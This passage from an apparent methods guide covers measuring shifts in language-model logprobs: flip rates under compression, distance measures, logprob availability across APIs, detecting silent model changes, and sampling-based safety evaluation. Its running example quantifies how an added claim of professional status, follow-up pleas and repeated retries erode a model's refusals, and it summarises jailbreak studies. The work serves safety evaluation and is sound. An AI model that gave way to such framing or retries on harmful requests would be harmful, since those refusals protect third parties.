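Accuracy scores can also hide differences between conditions. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues compared language models with copies that stored their numbers in fewer bits. Across six compression methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but as many as 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. They called these switches flips and proposed reporting them alongside accuracy. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (2021), Canwen Xu and colleagues had already measured how often compressed models agreed with the originals.

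Their definition leaves out changes in the top token from one wrong answer to another. Including these changes would have raised the counts on multiple-choice tests by 20% to 40%.

The gains and losses balance, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right, because wrong answers change more often. Dutta and colleagues explain that the leading options are closer together when the model is wrong. When they compressed Llama2-70b to four bits, 5.0% of its right answers to MMLU questions changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. Some of those wrong answers became right, which offset the losses.

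The average logprob of a text can stay the same because increases for some tokens can offset decreases for others.

### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on the question.

| Measure | What it tells the researcher | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Which answer gained, and by how much | Misses changes that don't affect the chosen answers |
| Margin | How close the greedy token is to changing | The runner-up may differ between conditions |
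| Total variation | How much probability moved overall | Doesn't show which answer gained |
| KL divergence | The average log-ratio between the distributions | A few positions can dominate the average |

Log-odds are the natural choice for the refusal experiment, which concerns one particular answer. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.731 and the runner-up has 0.10, the margin is 2.0, but the log-odds of refusing are only 1.0 because they compare "Sorry" with all other tokens combined.

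Total variation and KL divergence are useful when a researcher doesn't know in advance which tokens might change. Neither measure can be negative, so effects in opposite directions can't cancel out. For the same reason, rounding makes both slightly positive even between two runs of one prompt, so she has to compare them with that baseline instead of with zero. KL divergence also depends on which condition comes first. If there are two possible outcomes and the probability of one falls from 95.3% to 73.1%, KL divergence is 0.17 in one direction and 0.27 in the other.

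Neither measure shows whether a change is good or bad. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) found that compressed models with a larger KL divergence from the original usually scored lower on benchmarks. But on prompts where models disagreed, choosing between them by KL divergence was right only 42% to 49% of the time.

### How well each distance predicts flips

In an October 2026 study of 802 altered models, Felicio tested how well total variation and KL divergence predict the number of changed tokens. For each original model, she took a reference text, usually the model's own greedy answers, and replayed it through the altered copies. She then compared the share of positions where the top token changed with the average distance between the distributions.

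The flip rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 between them and 95% of the ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. For example, if the average total variation was 0.02, the top token typically changed at about 2% of positions. To calculate the distances, she used the original's 64 most likely tokens and combined the rest into one entry. Using the whole vocabulary typically made the total variation only 0.1% larger.

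A simplified case shows why the ratio might be close to 1. Suppose only two tokens compete, the margins between them are spread evenly with ρ positions per unit of margin, and a change moves each margin up or down by a small amount d with equal probability. A flip requires a margin below d and a downward move, so the flip rate is ρd/2.

If the leading token has probability p, the total variation at one position is about p(1 − p)d, where p(1 − p) is the rate at which p changes with the margin. As the margin grows from zero, p rises from 1/2 toward 1, so the integral of p(1 − p) over all margins is 1/2. The average total variation is therefore also ρd/2.

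Real distributions involve more tokens and uneven margins. These two differences from the simple case largely offset each other in Felicio's data, but they may not in other data.

KL divergence was less reliable because the flip rate follows its square root, while studies usually report its average over many tokens. Suppose the average KL divergence over 100 positions is 0.01. If every position has the same value, Felicio's measurements imply an average total variation of about 0.047. If one position has a value of 1 and the rest have 0, the average total variation is only about 0.005. One text could therefore have ten times as many flips as another with the same average KL divergence.

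The choice between KL divergence and total variation matters mainly for comparisons between studies. Felicio compared pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the two models came from different original models and texts, ranking them by KL divergence gave the wrong order 10.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for total variation. With the same original model and text, the error rates were 0.2% for KL divergence and 0.0% for total variation, so either measure would work.

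She then tested both measures on Python code, after registering her predictions. In eight models from the main study, the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05, as predicted. Three predictions about KL divergence each failed in at least half of the models. The prediction that different kinds of alteration with the same KL divergence would cause similar numbers of flips failed in all eight.

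In a further test on three new models, some predictions about total variation also failed. On code, the registered minimum for the ratio was 0.99, but the ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 0.987 for Granite-3.3-8B.

A researcher should not use this ratio to predict how a new prompt will affect the text. Felicio altered the models while keeping the prompts fixed, and most of her alterations moved the logits roughly like random noise. An added sentence can instead push the logits in the same direction on every prompt. In the refusal experiment, the total variation is at least 0.953 − 0.731 = 0.222, from which the ratio would predict about 47 flips in 200 prompts. None occurred, because refusal had a large enough lead on every prompt to survive the shift.

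### Reporting the result

A report of the refusal experiment could read as follows:

> "The greedy answer was a refusal on all 200 prompts in both conditions, so the flip rate is below about 1.5% (95% confidence). The added sentence lowered the average log-odds of refusing from 3.0 to 1.0, a drop of 2.0 (95% interval 1.97 to 2.03). Average log-odds differed by at most 0.03 between repeated runs of the same condition."

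The researcher should also state which tokens counted as a refusal, how she checked them, how many independent requests the prompts represent, and what varied between the repeated runs. The confidence interval accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts, so readers need the baseline to judge variation from the server.

A researcher who finds no shift should report the smallest shift she was likely to detect. Kaplan puts this at 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of detection. If the shift has a standard deviation of 0.2 across 200 independent prompts, that is 0.04 in the log-odds. Since the server alone can move the average by 0.03, she would need several paired runs before attributing a shift that small to the prompt.

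## What can be detected when an API returns little or no probability data

A researcher who runs a model on her own server can save every logit, but the API for a hosted model may return 20 logprobs per token, one, or none. Some APIs also don't allow a temperature of zero. She can still measure changes in the probabilities, but she needs more requests when the API returns less data.

### Which APIs return logprobs

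As of 9 November 2026, OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* says the endpoint can return up to 20 logprobs per output token. The endpoint returns none for the prompt, so researchers can't use it for forced replay. If a sampled token is not among the 20 most likely, its logprob appears as −9999.0, which would ruin any average that included it.

OpenAI warns that support for such options differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," which some GPT-5 models return. In another user's tests in 2026, GPT-5.1 returned the top five logprobs, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one and failed when asked for more. A later post reports 20 logprobs from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. The older chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return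 logprobs, but OpenAI plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027.

As of April 2026, Berry lists three sources of logprobs: Google's Gemini 2.0 and later, OpenAI's models, and some open-weight models on Fireworks and Together. He does not list Anthropic, though his tool also connects to its models. Availability also depends on the interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support them.

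Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues ran the widest survey of logprob availability in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). In late 2025, they sent a request to every endpoint (one model from one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. A few months later, Berry found that only OpenAI's models returned them through OpenRouter. Either availability had narrowed or his check was less complete, so researchers should send a test request before designing an experiment around logprobs.

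| API | Logprobs per output token | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, models that support the option | Up to 20 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 models | None, 1, 5 or 20, depending on the model and date | Users' tests, 2026 |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 and later | Available | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Not among Berry's sources | April 2026 |
| xAI, through OpenRouter | 8 | Late 2025 |
| Azure and Fireworks, through OpenRouter | 5 | Late 2025 |
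| Other OpenRouter providers that return logprobs | 20 | Late 2025 |

### Temperature on reasoning models

In November 2026, OpenAI's reference gave a temperature range of 0 to 2 with a default of 1, but many reasoning models have accepted only the default. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reported that GPT-5 nano, released in August 2025, rejected 0.1 with a message that it supported only 1. Later models are less restrictive when reasoning is off. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, accepts a temperature when reasoning is off. After GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026, a user reported in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature without any other setting, while GPT-5.5 did not.

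A request can also succeed without the temperature taking effect. A user in the logprobs thread suspected that OpenAI's API might silently drop the setting for some models. Intermediate software may also drop it. According to NVIDIA's undated page *openai reasoning*, the company's guardrails library removes the temperature from requests to OpenAI's o-series and to GPT-5 and later. The model would then sample at temperature 1 even though the researcher's script sets it to 0. She can check by asking several times for the first line of a story. If the answers diverge within the first few words, the temperature is almost certainly not zero.

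### Measuring a margin with a bias

Some models accept a temperature and a bias on individual tokens but return no logprobs. GPT-5's chat version was one of them in 2025, according to a table in the thread on GPT-5 temperatures. OpenAI says the `logit_bias` option adds a number between −100 and 100 to a token's logit before the decoder picks a token.

At temperature zero, a researcher could use this option to measure how far one answer leads another. In the lease example, "Yes" led "No" by 3.0 without the added sentence and by 0.2 with it. The smallest bias she can add to "No" that changes the answer equals the lead. If she starts with a range of 0 to 16 and halves it with each request, seven requests narrow the lead to within 0.125. Near that value, rounding can change the answer between repeats. OpenAI warns that the exact effect of a bias varies by model, so she should first try the method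 on a model whose logprobs she can see.

### Logprob tracking

A provider can change a hosted model in the middle of an experiment. OpenAI's API used to help users notice such changes with `system_fingerprint`, a code for the server's configuration, but the reference marked it as deprecated in November 2026. Chauvin and colleagues developed logprob tracking, which detects changes from the logprobs of a single token:

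1. Send the letter "x" and request one token of output with the top logprobs. Repeat this, for example, ten times.
2. Collect ten more responses later.
3. List every token that appears in any response. If a response leaves one out, assign it the lowest logprob in that response.
4. Average each token's logprob within each set and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences over all tokens is the test statistic, S.
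5. Shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups of ten and recompute S. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose only two tokens appear. Their average logprobs are −0.50 and −1.20 in the first set, and −0.56 and −1.10 in the second. S is then (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.004.

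Checking whether the logprobs are exactly equal would raise constant false alarms, because changes in load and hardware alter them slightly. The shuffles show how large S gets from this noise alone. This estimate is valid only if the noise makes responses within a set no more alike than responses from different sets, which may be false if all ten responses in a set come from one busy minute. Spreading the requests over a day reduces this problem.

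One unrelated prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, which changes the logits on every prompt. Using a 33-token prompt instead of "x" improved detection by only about one percentage point.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five models with up to 8 billion parameters, mixing their prompts with other traffic to create realistic noise. They compared it with two text-only methods. One measures accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, model equality testing, compares the 50-token answers that models give to 25 prompts. The score in the table is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

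| Method | Score | 95% interval | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so logprob tracking was not clearly more accurate across the whole benchmark, but it was much cheaper and better at detecting small changes. It scored at least 0.9 with only 0.1% of a model's weights set to zero. The algebra questions reached that score with about 6% set to zero, and model equality testing with half. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

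LoRA fine-tuning was harder for every method to detect because it moves the weights much less. In the smallest model, 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one step of full fine-tuning.

The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. A researcher who needs them sooner can send all ten requests during her experiment for a fraction of a cent.

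Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. To avoid false alarms, they required S to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7, so the live results do not show that the method can detect a single training step in practice. They also could not confirm the changes. Two providers declined to give details, and two did not reply.

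A researcher can alternate "x" with her experimental prompts to check that the model stayed the same throughout. This test is a poor way to compare the two experimental prompts, because with enough samples it would nearly always detect a difference but would not measure how far the log-odds moved.

### Near-ties as a measuring instrument

The near-ties between tokens that make ordinary temperature-zero experiments fragile can also be used to detect model changes from text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called B3IT, which is used to find prompts on which two tokens almost tie and then check whether the model keeps alternating between them.

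Low temperature is what makes these prompts sensitive. With two tokens, let p be the probability of one of them and d a small change in the difference between their logits. The squared change in p, divided by the variance of a single sampled answer, is approximately

p(1 − p) × d² / T².

As the temperature falls, this grows without limit if the tokens are tied and shrinks to zero if one of them is more likely, for the same reason as in Jones's feedback loop. Chauvin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole vocabulary.

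Suppose an update raises the logit of one of two tied tokens by 0.01. At T = 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the change reliably would take over 600,000 samples each before and after the update. At T = 0.01, the probability rises from 50% to 73%, which takes about 66 samples each to detect. If the tokens' logits had started 0.5 apart, the runner-up's probability at T = 0.01 would be below 10⁻²¹ both before and after, and no realistic number of samples would reveal the update.

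B3IT has a search stage and a detection stage:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, or the lowest available, and keep those that give more than one first token.
2. Sample each of these prompts 50 times as a reference.
3. Later, send five of them three times each and compare the answers with the reference.

The search is cheapest with three tries per prompt unless more than 75% of the candidates are near-ties, and in practice far fewer are. In nine open-weight models, the search found between 105 and 1,182 near-tied prompts among 20,000 candidates.

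The proof assumes that a model picks at random among tied tokens. Serving software usually breaks ties by a fixed rule, so at temperature zero any variation must come from rounding that changes with the load or hardware. The search would therefore find nothing on a fully repeatable server. On an ordinary server, a change in traffic could alter how often each answer appears even if the model stays the same.

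The simplest detection rule reports a change if any token appears in only one of the two sets. If two answers are equally likely, three new samples will all be the same answer 25% of the time, and the rule will then give a false alarm. With ten new samples, the false alarm rate falls to 0.2%. The rule almost never misses a model that now always gives one of the two answers, because the 50 reference samples practically always contain both.

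But with five prompts and three samples each, at least one prompt would raise a false alarm 76% of the time. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the total variation between the new and reference answers over the five prompts. By chance, all five prompts would each give three matching answers in only one test out of 1,024.

On the altered models, B3IT scored 0.90 with hourly monitoring that cost $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method scored 0.61 at that cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 on models altered by a single step of fine-tuning. Logprob tracking did slightly better than B3IT overall.

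Of 131 live endpoints, 78% had at least one near-tied prompt. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave varying answers to only a small share of prompts around January 2026, which suggests that its temperature setting worked. On Amazon Bedrock, the same model gave no varying answers in nearly 15,000 requests. A prompt that was near-tied on one endpoint was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be near-tied for a different model, so the search for near-tied prompts has to be repeated for each model.

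Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to monitor 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The confirmed case shows that B3IT can detect a model replacement on a live API, but it doesn't show how sensitive the method is to small updates there.

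A researcher who can see only the output text can also use borderline prompts to compare two conditions. In the earlier test of the user's name, six answers changed in one direction and five in the other, as rounding would produce. If all 11 had changed in the same direction, chance alone would produce that result in only about one in 1,000 experiments, assuming the prompts were independent.

### Repeated sampling

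The most general method is to sample answers at T = 1 and count them. It works on reasoning models that accept no other temperature, and it measures whole answers instead of only the first token.

In the refusal example, an added sentence raised the probability of a non-refusal from 4.7% to 26.9%, but every greedy answer was still a refusal. Sampling one answer to each of the 200 requests would have revealed the effect from the text alone, because about 9 answers would have been non-refusals without the sentence and about 54 with it.

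Far fewer samples would have been enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, the number of independent samples per condition is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the power. For 4.7% and 26.9%, n is about 40. The formula slightly underestimates n here, because 40 samples from the first condition would contain only about two non-refusals. An exact test would need closer to 50.

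The table starts from the same log-odds of refusing, 3.0, and shows how n grows as the shift gets smaller.

| Log-odds of refusing with the added sentence | Drop in log-odds | Non-refusal rate | Samples per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 26.9% | 39 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 11.9% | 229 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 7.6% | 1,120 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 5.7% | 7,950 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 5.2% | 33,200 |

For small shifts, halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to detect it. Detecting a log-odds shift of 0.5 from text alone takes over 1,000 samples per condition. With logprobs, the same shift would stand out after a single request per condition, because the log-odds on one prompt differed by only about 0.1 between repeated runs.

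Borderline requests require fewer samples. If the model refuses a request half the time, detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 6,300 samples per condition instead of 33,200. But the sentence may have a different effect on requests that the model firmly refuses.

OpenAI's API can return up to 128 answers to one request, which saves paying for the prompt each time. To estimate a refusal rate, spreading the samples over many different prompts is usually better, since repeated answers to one prompt don't increase the number of prompts tested.

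### What remains hidden

None of these methods can recover activations. They would miss the password in the earlier example unless one of the requests named the employee.

Change detection also doesn't identify the cause. New weights, a compressed copy of the model, a different system prompt and a new kernel can all change the same logprobs. One of the 37 changes that logprob tracking flagged was probably superficial, because the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't. The methods can also miss real changes. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the token that ends a response more likely, which might not affect the first token.

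Hidden reasoning also makes two prompts harder to compare. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its visible answer, so the answer's logprobs come from contexts that already differ in ways the researcher can't see. B3IT failed on two models on Amazon Bedrock because the API hid their reasoning, including the first token they generated.

A refusal may come from a separate filter rather than the model. When OpenAI's API removes content with such a filter, it gives `content_filter` as the reason the answer ended. Researchers should record the reason given for each answer and count the filtered answers separately, because a change in their number may reflect the filter's response to the added sentence rather than the model's.

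## What a difference in logits says about behaviour

In the refusal experiment, the sentence "The user is a licensed professional" lowered the log-odds of refusing by 2.0 without changing any of the 200 greedy answers. Whether that counts as a change in behaviour depends on how people will use the model.

### The text-only view

A person who sends a request sees only the text of the reply, as does a program that reads it to decide whether to issue a refund. The logits differ at least slightly between most runs, so if every such difference counted as a change in behaviour, hardly any two runs would behave alike. Under the text-only view, a difference counts only if it changes a token, which avoids this problem. On this view the added sentence had no effect, because the model refused all 200 requests with or without it.

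That view is correct for a service that always decodes greedily, receives only those 200 requests, ends each conversation after one reply and never updates the model. It is also a good reason not to read much into tiny shifts. The average log-odds moved by up to 0.03 between repeated runs of the same condition, and even at temperature 1 a shift of that size would change only about one answer in 700. But few services meet all four conditions, and a shift of 2.0 can matter if any one of them fails.

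### Sampling above temperature zero

Let L be the log-odds of refusing at temperature 1. If the model is choosing between two tokens, dividing their logits by T also divides L by T, so the probability of not refusing is

1 / (1 + exp(L / T)).

The table applies this formula to the average log-odds in the experiment.

| Temperature | Non-refusals per 1,000 requests, without the sentence (L = 3.0) | With the sentence (L = 1.0) |
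|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 269 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 193 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 119 |
| 0.2 | fewer than 0.001 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature makes non-refusals rarer in both conditions but increases the ratio between the two rates. The sentence makes a non-refusal about 6 times as likely at temperature 1 and 48 times as likely at 0.5, and the difference between the conditions disappears only at temperature zero.

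Services can also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "Sorry" is the only token in the set when its probability is 95.3%, so the model always refuses. When its probability is 73.1%, the set includes other tokens, and the 269 non-refusals remain. Top-p sampling would therefore make the effect of the sentence larger.

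These counts assume that one token determines whether the model refuses and that there are only two options for that token. The second assumption doesn't affect the counts at temperature 1, because "Sorry" has the same probability however the rest is divided. At other temperatures, it can change them substantially. Suppose the remaining 26.9% is spread evenly over ten different openings. At temperature 0.5, the decoder squares every probability and rescales the total to 1, which reduces the combined share of ten small probabilities more than the share of one large one. The expected number of non-refusals is then 13 per 1,000 instead of 119. A researcher who has saved the top 20 logprobs can avoid the second assumption by rescaling all of them.

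The first assumption fails if an answer doesn't continue the way it began. If a tenth of the answers that don't begin with "Sorry" later become refusals, the 269 falls to 242.

Real models don't always follow the simple formula. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A second model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the label varied among the five runs on 5.1% of requests at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature 1. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1 (3.0%), although the table above would predict a rise.

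Larsen suggests that sampling at this temperature produced less coherent responses, which didn't help with the request. The model may also have favoured answering some requests to begin with, in which case a higher temperature would make it refuse them more often. When the log-odds of refusal are −1.0, the formula predicts an answer 88% of the time at temperature 0.5 but only 73% at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B complied fully in 46% of its responses to 112 copyright requests, so the set probably contained many requests that it favoured answering.

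### Other prompts, longer conversations and further training

A service that decodes greedily can still expose the difference if its prompts vary. Suppose that rewording a request shifts the log-odds of refusal with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the log-odds start at 3.0, a rewording would have to lower them by six standard deviations to change the greedy answer, which practically never happens. If they start at 1.0, a drop of two standard deviations is enough, and about 23 rewordings in 1,000 would get a non-refusal.

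Conversations also add text to the context. Suppose the user replies to the refusal with "I need this for a patient today", which lowers the log-odds of refusing again by 1.5. Without the sentence about the licensed professional, the log-odds fall from 3 to 1.5 and the model refuses a second time, but with that sentence they fall from 1 to −0.5 and the model writes something else.

At temperature 1, users can try again after a refusal. In ten new conversations, the chance of at least one non-refusal is 38% without the sentence and 96% with it. Repeated attempts within one conversation may be less successful, because the earlier refusal is in the model's context.

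A later training run can have the same effect as the user's reply. If it lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1.5 on every request, the greedy answers stay the same in one condition and change in the other. We can't predict from the original logits what the training will do, but they show how large a shift would change the greedy answers in each condition.

All three calculations assume that the effects are additive, but the added sentence might matter less after a user has explained the request. The researcher can test the assumption by measuring the log-odds with the sentence alone, with the user's explanation alone, and with both.

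### Rare failures

A failure too unlikely to appear in a test can still occur when a model answers many requests. If each of k independent answers has probability q of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 0.01, this is about 15% for 16 answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to argue that deterministic evaluation creates an illusion of safety. A greedy test detects no risk for any prompt whose greedy answer is safe, however likely the harmful alternatives are.

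The formula is sound, but the paper's numbers are weak evidence. The paper compares one greedy answer to each jailbreak prompt with eight sampled answers, and counts the sampled test as a failure if any of the eight is harmful, which gives sampling more chances to fail. On this measure, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fails on 6% of prompts under greedy decoding and 32% under sampling. DeepSeek-R1-Distill fails on 3% and 28%, respectively.

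Eight attempts are more likely than one to include a failure, even if sampling is no riskier than greedy decoding. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 32% chance of at least one failure in eight attempts would mean a 4.7% failure rate per answer, which is less than the greedy rate of 6%. Prompts differ in risk, which would raise the average rate per answer, but the size of the increase can't be calculated from this comparison.

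Joshi and colleagues also report that the hidden share of risk is larger in stronger models. They calculate this share by dividing the hidden risk, which is the gap between the two rates, by the sampled rate. Across five of the seven models, the share rises from 45% to 89% because the sampled rate falls from 55% to 28%, while the gap is almost constant at 25 to 27 percentage points.

A more basic problem is that Joshi and colleagues say these results come from simulations. They also describe the values in their main table on reasoning as simulated, and label a plot of classification accuracy a placeholder. The results are therefore better read as illustrations of the argument than as measurements.

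*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that small probabilities matter. The researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions on each of several dangerous substances and measured how likely each request was to produce a particular harmful output. They could compute most of these probabilities from logprobs, without waiting for the model to write the output.

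They then used a small set of requests to forecast the highest probability, p, in a much larger one. Their method assumes that −ln p falls as a power of n, the number of requests. Suppose −ln p is 16 for the riskiest of 100 requests, a probability of about one in nine million, and 8 for the riskiest of 1,000, or about one in 3,000. The value halves each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast is 4 for 10,000 requests and 2 for 100,000, or probabilities of 1.8% and 13.5%. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly produce no harmful text, but its logprobs would be enough to forecast a serious risk in a larger deployment.

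When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. They fitted the trend to only the ten highest values, so the forecasts depend on which requests happen to be among the 900. They also warn that the probability of one fixed output may not match the chance of getting useful instructions in any form. Repeated sampling measures that chance more directly but takes far more computation.

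### Greedy scores and sampled scores

Research on ability had already shown that greedy and sampled answers can score differently. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang et al., 2024) compared greedy scores with the average score of 16 to 128 samples at temperature 1 on seven benchmarks. Greedy decoding usually scored higher. On HumanEval's programming problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and averaged 31.8% with sampling, while GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 89.6% to 84.1%. The main exception was AlpacaEval, a set of mostly simple open-ended requests, where sampling usually scored slightly higher.

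The decoding method could change which model scored higher. On the technical questions in Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B scored higher than Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lower with sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

Joshi and colleagues claim the opposite, that greedy decoding understates models' ability, but they score the samples differently. They take a majority vote or count a question as solved if any sample is right, whereas Song and colleagues' main comparison uses the average score across samples. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. Its samples score 60% on average, a majority vote of nine is right 73% of the time, and at least one of the nine is right more than 99.9% of the time. The greedy answer scores either 0% or 100% on that question, so its score can be higher or lower than any of these figures.

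A correct greedy answer can prove very little, as one of Song and colleagues' examples shows. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if that comes to more than $10 per class attended. The task is to work out how many classes he can miss. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was 4, which is correct, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. Its greedy reasoning was also wrong, because it divided $60 by ten to get $6 per class, then subtracted that 6 from the ten classes.

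### What repeatable runs are for

Repeatability is still useful. To find out why a model gave a harmful answer, a developer needs to reproduce it. Developers also run regression tests to check that outputs stay the same after a software change, which works only if the outputs don't vary for other reasons. An auditor may need to confirm that a stored answer came from a particular model. Joshi and colleagues accept these uses, along with some forms of reinforcement learning, and object only to making deterministic output the norm for evaluation and deployment.

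Repeatable computation doesn't require greedy decoding. Batch-invariant kernels make the logits repeatable, but the decoder can still sample from them instead of always taking the largest. If the server also records the random seed, it can repeat a sampled answer exactly, and new seeds give new answers from the same distribution. A researcher can therefore estimate how often rare failures occur by sampling, and still replay each one she finds.

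### First tokens that disagree with the answer

Logits can also suggest a change in behaviour that wouldn't appear in the text. Multiple-choice tests often compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token and take the highest as the model's answer. This method fails when the model would begin its answer with a different token. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.95, "C" 0.02 and "A" 0.01. The test records "C", but the model might go on to write "Sure! My answer is A."

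*My Answer is C* compared the first-token choice with the written answer for six models, asking each question ten times with the options in different orders. On questions about public issues, the two disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.3% for the 70B version. On MMLU, they disagreed 51.4% of the time for the 7B model and 9.0% for Mixtral-8x7B. The 7B model scored 41.0% on MMLU when judged by its text and 34.9% when judged by its first token.

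Telling a model to start with a letter usually reduced the mismatch, but showing it an example could increase it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose "C" about 85% of the time for Llama-2-70B-Chat, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked for a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. An experimenter who added such an example in one condition would find a large shift in the log-odds towards "C" but much less change in what the model wrote.

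The follow-up *Look at the Text* (2024) altered the prompts in many ways and found written answers more stable than first-token choices, except in Mistral, where the two agreed and were about equally stable. Both studies date from early 2024, so their rates may not apply to newer models.

A low combined probability for the answer letters, such as the 0.03 for "C" and "A" above, is a first sign that the model may write an introduction before giving its letter. The researcher can then let the model write that introduction, replay it under both conditions, and compare the letters at the point where the answer appears. As with refusals, she should also read some full answers, because "A" can be the first word of a sentence such as "A tenant may leave if…" rather than the choice of option A.

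### Reasoning models

A reasoning model's answer is often settled before the model writes the answer token. That token may then be almost certain, even if the model could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. The karate problem is probably a small example of this. Once the model has written "10 − 6 =", the next token is almost certain to be "4", although most sampled solutions ended differently.

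The probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

P(answer) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(answer | r),

where r is one complete piece of reasoning. The logprob of the answer token in a single run gives only P(answer | r), for the r that the model happened to write.

Suppose a reasoning model is asked the question about the lease, and its sampled reasoning concludes that the tenant may leave 90% of the time without the sentence about the landlord and 60% of the time with it. After either conclusion, the model writes the matching answer with probability 0.999. If greedy decoding follows reasoning that leads to "Yes" in both conditions, the log-odds of "Yes" at the answer are 6.9 both times. A researcher who compares these log-odds finds no shift, even though the sentence lowers the overall probability of "Yes" from 90% to 60%.

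Forced replay uses the same reasoning in both conditions, so it shows only how the added sentence affects the last step. But the sentence may mainly affect which reasoning the model writes, which replay can't show. The reliable check is to sample the reasoning and the answer together many times in each condition and count the answers.

If the researcher can see the reasoning, she can also look for the point where the model settles on an answer. She cuts the text off after each sentence, adds "The answer is" and reads the log-odds. If they rise from 0.5 after the second sentence to 6.5 after the third, she can examine the third sentence more closely. Forcing an early answer puts the model in a situation it wouldn't normally reach, so this test can suggest an explanation but can't replace the count.

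### Sampling at the temperature of actual use

Researchers should make the final check of any claim about behaviour by running the model with the temperature, top-p value and system prompt its users will have, and judging its complete answers. Larsen's results show why a repeatable greedy test can't replace this check. For Llama-3.1-8B, one greedy run agreed with the majority label of five greedy runs on 98.7% of requests, which is good evidence about a service running at temperature zero. At temperature 1, a single run agreed with the majority of five on only 90.3%, and even a majority label doesn't show how often the model gives the less common response.

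Labelling introduces its own errors. Larsen found that the judging model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical responses from Qwen2.5-7B. Such errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. If a judge mistakes 2% of refusals for answers, it will count 66 non-refusals per 1,000 responses when there are only 47. Researchers should therefore label some responses by hand and have the judge label some of them twice.

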